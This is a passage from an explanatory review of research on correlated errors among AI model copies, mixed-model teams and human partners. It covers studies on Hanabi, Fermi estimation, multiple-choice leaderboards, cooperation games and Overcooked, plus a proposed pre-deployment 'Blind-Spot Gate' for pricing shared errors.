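People also make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed three existing collections of human judgements: 2,571 people labelling images, 2,442 people judging emotions in video clips, and 6,608 forecasters answering questions about world events. Three people judging the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as independent observers of the same accuracy would be. For emotions and forecasts, the factor was 2.7.

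More accurate forecasters were all wrong together less often, but the improvement was much smaller than it would have been if their errors were independent. Among the most accurate tenth, three people were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected from independent errors. These people weren't copies of one another, so a high rate of joint errors doesn't by itself prove that a team's members think alike, because the questions may just be difficult.

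Shared errors can also help when a team needs all three members to be right. In the human data, teams from the most accurate third of forecasters succeed on 64.5% of questions under this rule, compared with the 55.5% expected if their errors were independent. Their errors tend to fall on the same questions, which leaves more questions on which nobody is wrong.

Sharing information seemed to matter more than sharing a method. After allowing for difficulty and accuracy, forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. People might have joined teams with others like themselves, so this doesn't prove that seeing the forecasts caused the shared errors. The pattern resembles the difference between a clone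 team and a public team, where every observer adopts one answer.

### Pricing the errors before using the model

Beaumaster and Schrater propose replacing the accuracy test with what they call the Blind-Spot Gate. It estimates the value of acting on a model's beliefs from three things: the cost of one wrong belief, the additional cost when two are wrong together, and how often the model makes those errors. The estimate is

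value = b₀ + Σ qᵤcᵤ + Σ qᵤᵥIᵤᵥ,

where b₀ is the gain when every belief is right, qᵤ is the probability that belief u is wrong, and cᵤ is the change in value when it alone is wrong. The last sum runs over pairs of beliefs. There, qᵤᵥ is the probability that u and v are both wrong, and Iᵤᵥ is the change in value beyond what the two errors would cause separately. The gate approves the model if the estimate is above zero.

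Suppose a team gains 2 points when two beliefs are right. One wrong belief costs 1 point, and two wrong beliefs cost 14, which is 12 more than two separate mistakes. Each belief is wrong 20% of the time. With independent errors, the estimated value is

2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − (0.04 × 12) = 1.12 points.

If the errors are fully shared, both beliefs are wrong 20% of the time, and the value is

2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − (0.2 × 12) = −0.8 points.

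The gate approves the model only when its errors are independent, although its accuracy is the same in both cases.

To measure how much harm wrong beliefs do, an evaluator runs a simulator with every belief correct, then runs it again with one or two deliberately made wrong and compares the results. The evaluator estimates the error probabilities from the model's answers to cases with known solutions. Neither step requires letting the model's beliefs guide a real team.

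Beaumaster and Schrater compared several rules on 57 combinations of team, task and penalty. For each combination, they used half of the games to make a decision and the other half to check it, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The table counts only mistakes that were too clear to be due to chance. The last column gives the average value lost compared with always making the right decision.

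| Rule | Harmful cases approved | Helpful cases rejected | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.056 |
| Costs of single errors | 8.6 | 1.7 | 0.085 |
| Costs of single errors and pairs, assuming independence | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.023 |
| Blind-Spot Gate | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.021 |
| Trying the team in half the games | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.008 |

Counting only the harm from single errors was worse than using accuracy, because most of the damage from a shared misreading occurs when several observers are wrong at once. The gate avoided harmful approvals by being conservative, but it rejected some helpful cases.

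Trying the team lost less value overall than using the gate when there were enough games. In Hanabi, the gate did better with up to 20 games, the two methods were about equal at 40, and trying the team did better from 80 on. The gate is therefore most useful when trying a team is expensive or dangerous.

Beaumaster and Schrater had developed the gate on these same 57 cases. They then applied it unchanged to seven trained classifiers in the task-assignment game and to a program that infers Hanabi conventions using Bayes' rule. On average, it approved 19 of the classifiers' 21 cases, none of them clearly harmful, while the accuracy test rejected all 21. On the Bayesian program, the gate approved a clearly harmful case in one of 20 divisions, and the accuracy test did so in 17. They had predicted that the gate would make no such mistake.

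The gate accounts only for pairs of errors, so it is less reliable when three or more interacting beliefs are often wrong together. Haiku 4.5 made about eight errors per game in task assignment, and the gate failed to detect the benefit of the model's consistent labels. The method also requires a simulator in which an evaluator can plant wrong beliefs, and it assumes that a model's errors are unrelated to how much harm they would do at that moment in the game.

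Beaumaster and Schrater used controlled games and one family of prompts, which they varied only by swapping labels. The observers also formed their beliefs without discussing them. Discussion could expose a mistake if one observer had read the teammate correctly, but it could also make a clone team more like a public team, with one wrong answer spreading to everyone.

Another safeguard is to let an observer decline to judge. In the Hanabi experiment, Beaumaster and Schrater had the Bayesian program give only safe hints to teammates it hadn't yet read. This worked better than the cautious team's play in all 30 versions they tested, and also better than acting on every belief. Removing the wall in the Cat and Dog game is similar, because the player gives up some possible points to avoid relying on a guess.

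### Predicting a teammate and adapting to one

The language models in this Hanabi test only had to infer conventions, and the program turned their answers into hints. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose a good response to that agent. They measure the response by its regret, the reward the model loses compared with the best possible play against the same partner.

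The simplest example is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. Llama-2 70B correctly predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves but didn't consistently play the move that would win. Its regret was 0.97 points per round, and a player who chose at random would have a regret of 1.

Telling Llama-3 70B what its opponent was about to play didn't fully solve the problem. Riemer and colleagues found that the model still had a regret of 0.24 points per round. A simple learning program that had to discover the opponent's habit for itself had a regret of only 0.08.

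A smaller model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning showed the opposite pattern, predicting only 63.7% of the moves but with a regret of just 0.07. Its regret was much higher, at 0.91, when the opponent responded to its earlier moves. A model can therefore be good at predicting moves or at responding to them without being good at both, although these models are now old.

Newer tests have started to measure responses in richer settings. *EnactToM*, by Juneja, Lu and colleagues, introduces 300 tasks in a simulated household where agents have private information and limited communication. They say that acting well on a partner's unstated beliefs remains largely untested. *ToMAS* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can report a partner's beliefs and still score 0% on difficult tasks that require using those beliefs.

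Riemer and colleagues chose simple programs as partners. They argue that language models playing with each other tend to produce familiar sequences of moves, which makes the games less useful for testing adaptation. Teams of copies have the same drawback, since a copy behaves much as the model would.

Riemer and colleagues also point out that some prediction errors affect a decision more than others. Beaumaster and Schrater's gate measures the harm from those errors, including those that several observers make together, but a program chooses the hints. If the language models played the Hanabi game themselves, a team could lose Dana's green 5 because every copy misread her convention, or because a copy read it correctly but gave the wrong hint. An evaluator could tell these failures apart by recording each copy's belief about Dana before it chooses a hint.

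## Replacing the copy with another model or a person

In Hanabi, a group of different Claude models observing the same teammate all misread it at the same time slightly less often than a group of copies of the best Claude model did. A replacement helps more when its mistakes differ more from the copy's. Researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models on ordinary test questions, but they have tested far fewer models with people.

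### Two models, one wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that rank models by accuracy. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Including the other questions would have made the comparison less clear, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

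| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options rather than four. Every pair of models on that leaderboard agreed more often than the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

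This differs from the measure of joint failure in the Hanabi test, where each teammate followed one of two conventions, so two observers who were both wrong always gave the same answer. With more options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. The team can then tell that at least one of them has made a mistake, which it can't do from their answers when both choose the same wrong option.

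Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, where the models' designs are public, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for these features. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The estimate was about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

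An evaluator who builds a mixed team from each developer's best model may be choosing models with unusually similar mistakes. Models with different names can also behave alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them.

Shared mistakes also affect models that check each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Models from the same developer as the grading model were often overrated the most.

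### How much of the agreement comes from the questions

The random rate of 33% assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose instead that one of them attracts 75% of the models that get the question wrong, and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities will give the same wrong answer

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 59%

of the time, almost exactly the average on HELM. The high agreement could come from the wording of the questions, with no similarity between models beyond finding the same option tempting.

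Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They couldn't tell whether the HELM models err independently or are so alike that their shared weaknesses look like difficult questions in the analysis. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to their developers than to the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that those models share some errors for reasons other than difficulty.

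The choice of baseline matters for open-ended answers too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that different models write much the same thing. The claim relied on a comparison with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt are similar partly because they share a topic, a language and a style, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. The models' excess similarity is much smaller when such pairs are the baseline.

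Both objections concern why models agree. A team that settles on the tempting wrong answer loses the point whatever the reason, but the reason matters when choosing a new teammate. If the models agree because the question itself is misleading, a model from another developer will probably be misled too.

### Thirty guesses at the same large number

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested mixed teams on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered 529 such questions about 350 times each. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so a guess of 10 million when the truth is 1 billion has an error of −2. They split the error of each answer into three parts:

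error = model's overall bias + model's average error on this question + random variation.

Averaging several answers from one model reduces only the random variation. Suppose the truth is 1 billion and a model's guesses range from 6 to 16 million. The average of thirty guesses would be about 10 million, still about 100 times too low. In the typical model, the question-specific part accounted for 91% of the variation in errors. Using a team of thirty copies instead of a single answer therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been just as large but equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

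Different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, but a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure. Measures that limit the influence of those questions gave 0.64 to 0.67. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but removing this shared trend hardly changed the correlation.

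The correlation ρ between single answers gives an effective number of observers,

n_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For copies, ρ is 0.906, so thirty answers are worth about 1.10 independent ones. For different models, ρ is 0.591, and thirty answers are worth 1.65. Even an unlimited supply of answers from different models would be worth only 1/0.591, or about 1.7. (Like Kohli's measure, this one uses correlations, so its results are not comparable with those for the Hanabi observers.)

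Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, who found a small effect of sharing a developer across far more models.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then calculated the error of all 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models. None was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. This is limited evidence against mixing, because about 70% of the mixtures didn't contain gpt-oss-20b, and that model had a large lead, with an average error of 1.63 powers of ten. Five other models had errors between 2.08 and 2.32. Mixing these five gave an error 6.6% lower than the average of their clone teams, which was about as good as copies of the best of the five.

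Mixing therefore helped a little when the models were about equally good, but it couldn't make up for replacing a strong model with weaker ones. Most mixed pairs in the maze also scored no higher than the stronger model did with its own copy. The Fermi study covered only fairly small models with their reasoning modes switched off, so larger reasoning models might gain more from mixing.

### Reading each other's solutions

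In these mixtures, the models answered separately and a program averaged the results. If teammates talk before answering, they may lose the differences that made mixing useful. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested this on 11 optimisation tasks, such as packing circles or finding a short route through 50 cities. A program scored each solution, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

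The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their scores differed clearly on six tasks, and each model scored highest on two of them. A team of copies of any one model scored zero on at least one task, while a mixed team never did.

The table shows how much interaction changed the average score compared with having the same models work separately.

| Type of interaction | Copies of one model | Different models |
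|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| A reviewer criticises a solution and a third agent refines it | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Agents debate their solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| One agent combines solutions that the others wrote separately | +0.012 | +0.016 |

In the first three methods, agents read complete solutions before writing their own. Different models' solutions became more alike after a single round, as the average distance between them fell from 0.315 to 0.229. In the fourth method, agents wrote their solutions without seeing the others', and the mixed team lost nothing. A fifth method, in which agents made a plan and then carried it out, lowered the scores of both kinds of team by about 0.15.

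Each number compares a team's result with that of its own members working separately. Separate work goes better with different models because the team can keep the best of several unlike solutions, so a mixed team has a higher baseline and can fall further below it when its members talk. The negative numbers therefore don't mean that mixed teams ended up with worse solutions than teams of copies.

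The results also depend heavily on one task, based on a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-4o always gave the same simple solution to it and scored 0.71, far more than the other two models. In a separate experiment on three tasks, using different models raised the score by 0.188, but without the Erdős task the gain was only 0.014, which could be due to chance.

Debate helped mixed teams when mistakes were easy to find. In the knapsack task, agents choose items without exceeding a weight limit, and a critic can simply suggest removing a heavy item. Mixed teams produced valid solutions in 10 of 10 debates, compared with 2 of 10 for copies. In another task, agents choose numbers so that no three are evenly spaced, and violations are hard to spot among the many combinations. Mixed teams produced no valid solutions in 10 debates on this task, while copies produced 6.

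Talking can also create agreement without improving accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič had five copies debate Fermi questions for three rounds. The typical spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their question-specific errors stayed the same. Accuracy improved slightly, but no more than when agents revised their answers alone. We can't tell from this study whether mixed teams do better, because a software bug showed some agents the wrong numbers in about a third of those teams.

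On tasks that each agent can do alone, an evaluator can record every agent's answer before the discussion and then check whether the discussion corrected mistakes or spread them. The comparison is less clean in Hanabi and the split maze, because the teammates hold different information and have to communicate.

### When one partner is less willing to cooperate

Teammates in Hanabi always want the same result, but agents that work for different people may not, in which case their willingness to cooperate also matters. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested this willingness in 25 models from seven developers, using 38 games, most of which give players partly conflicting interests.

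One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In this and similar games, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In games that mainly require players to coordinate, the models' scores were much closer together, between 0.62 and 0.85.

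The four larger Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Other developers' models varied widely. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several versions. A model's developer is therefore a poor predictor of how a new model will behave.

Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other and a set of simple programs, but the nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only the programs. This difference in opponents may explain some of the gap between 1.5% and 71.5%. It can't explain all of it, because after an opponent had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2.1%.

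A test with copies can hide such differences. Gemini 3 Pro usually cooperated through the ninth of ten rounds and always defected in the last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Two copies of Gemini that did this would each get 1 point in the last round. Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round 57% of the time, so if it played Gemini as it played the programs, Gemini would often get 5 points in that round and Opus would get 0. Affonso didn't test this pair.

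### Self-play cooks in a kitchen with people

Researchers had tested agents with human partners before language models could play such games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the simplified Overcooked kitchens that later studies used. They trained some agents by self-play and others with a program that imitated recorded human play. They tested both groups of agents with a second imitation program, built from different recordings, and with 60 people recruited online.

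The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies, but their scores dropped sharply with the human imitation, and they struggled to do as well as a program that only copied human moves. Human mistakes don't fully explain the drop, because an agent trained with the same imitation scored much higher with it.

The agents' habits explain many of the failures. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the upper of two cookers. When a person filled the lower one, the agents stood waiting for soup from the upper one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents often acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept bumping into people who came the other way until those people moved aside.

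When paired with real people, the agents trained with the human imitation did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about equally well in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than when they were paired with the imitation program. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents. In a cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play agent kept trying to take one route to the delivery area even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear.

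A human partner can therefore make an inflexible agent look better than a fixed program would. The team's score alone doesn't show who adapted, so an evaluator would also have to record how often each player gave way or changed plans.

### Hanabi partners trained on human games

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, created artificial partners that play Hanabi much as people do. They collected 147,621 games from hanab.live, a website whose players share a set of strategies called the H-Group conventions. They first trained a network to imitate these games, then improved it through self-play, with a penalty for moving too far from human play.

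The second step was necessary because one unusual move could lead pure imitators to a position they had never seen. In three-player games, teams of pure imitators lost all their lives in about 71% of games. Further training reduced this to about 0.3%, and the resulting partners still predicted people's moves almost as well as the pure imitators did.

The table shows how several agents scored with these partners. A team that loses all its lives scores 0.

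| Agent | Two players: mean | Median | Three players: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | | |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1, told the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| The human-like partners themselves | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

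The off-belief agents did best in two-player games without learning from human games. The same kind of agent scored only about 3.6 when paired with ordinary self-play agents, so a low score with one unfamiliar partner doesn't imply a low score with people.

DeepSeek R1 was the only language model in the test, and it played 100 games rather than 1,000. Its median score of 0 in two-player games means that it lost all its lives in at least half of them. With the conventions in its prompt, its mean was 9.91, so it must have averaged at least 19.8 points in the games it survived. It seems to have cooperated either well or very badly, which the mean alone does not show.

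Describing the conventions to R1 nearly doubled its score in two-player games but added only 0.24 points in three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two-player result suggests that R1 did poorly without the description partly because it hadn't learned the conventions its partners used, or had learned them but didn't apply them.

R1's score of 5.43 isn't comparable with its score in Ramesh and colleagues' clone teams, because the scoring rules and prompts were different. Researchers would have to test R1 with a copy of itself under the same conditions to find out how much changing partners lowered its score.

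These partners also represent only one community of players. Someone who plays Hanabi with family may never have heard of the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the partners in games with real people.

### Secret words and human hints

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) compared copies, other models and people in one word game. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. Alice receives a code such as 2-3-4 and gives one public hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob tries to work out the code, and so does their opponent Eve, who sees all the hints and past codes but not the keywords. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns.

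The language models did no better with their own copies than with other models. The number of misunderstandings depended mainly on how capable Bob was. This may be because ordinary words have shared meanings, so Bob could connect "Zeus" with thunder without a private convention. The models' success at matching each other in the naming games suggests that different language models also tend to have similar associations.

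Partners whose word associations differ can misunderstand each other's hints. Two simple programs each choose hints by how close words are in their own table of word meanings. "Oil" is the 50th closest hint for "fire" in the first program's table, but it isn't among the closest 1,000 in the second's. When the programs could choose from a long list of possible hints, each played very well with its own copy, but they misunderstood each other in most games.

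Copies could in principle do better by working out what they would have guessed in the other's place, but the models were poor at this. Lupu and colleagues had each model guess the keywords as Eve. Separately, they showed it the real keywords and asked what another player in Eve's position would have guessed. The answer matched the model's own earlier guess at most 10% of the time.

To compare models with people, they recorded ten games between human pairs and a language model playing Eve. They then replayed the games with a model in Bob's place.

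| Who interprets the human hints | Misunderstandings (at most 20) | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original human partner | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 32B version | 19.7 | 0% | 4.4 |

The distilled version of R1 was the strongest language model in games among models, but it did worse than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B when the hints came from humans. An evaluator who replaced the copy only with other models would have missed this weakness.

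The replay probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they would in a live game, because the person giving hints could adjust them to what the human partner had understood, but not to a model that joined afterwards. Ten games are also too few to reliably separate Claude 3.7 from the human partner on misunderstandings, although the gap for the other models is large. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

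### Choosing a partner to expose a problem

The right replacement depends on what the evaluator wants to find. If a model uses a lit lamp to mean "cat", a second model that reads it as "dog" reveals the problem with little effort. If both read it as "cat", the convention may still be one that only language models share. Testing more models won't necessarily reveal this, but testing a person who reads the lamp differently will.

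But no single person can represent everyone. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with several trained agents in the ring-shaped kitchen and followed noticeably different conventions. The most successful agent had learned several human-like conventions rather than one, and it coped better when people departed from them.

People may also want different things, even when the rules reward every player equally. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent that had trained with a varied group of self-play partners still added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. A low score with this cook could come from the agent's inflexibility or the cook's unusual preference, so an evaluator should test the agent with several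 people, over several games each.

Tests with people are expensive, so researchers build stand-ins from recorded games. A stand-in can play thousands of games under identical conditions, but it represents only the people in the recordings and may not adapt as they would. An evaluator could use other models and stand-ins to find likely problems, then check them in a smaller number of games with people.

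Even replacing a copy with a person won't expose every shared error, because the same question can mislead both people and models. If the whole team agrees on a wrong answer, changing the partner may leave the score unchanged. The evaluator can find such errors only by comparing each member's answer with a known correct one.
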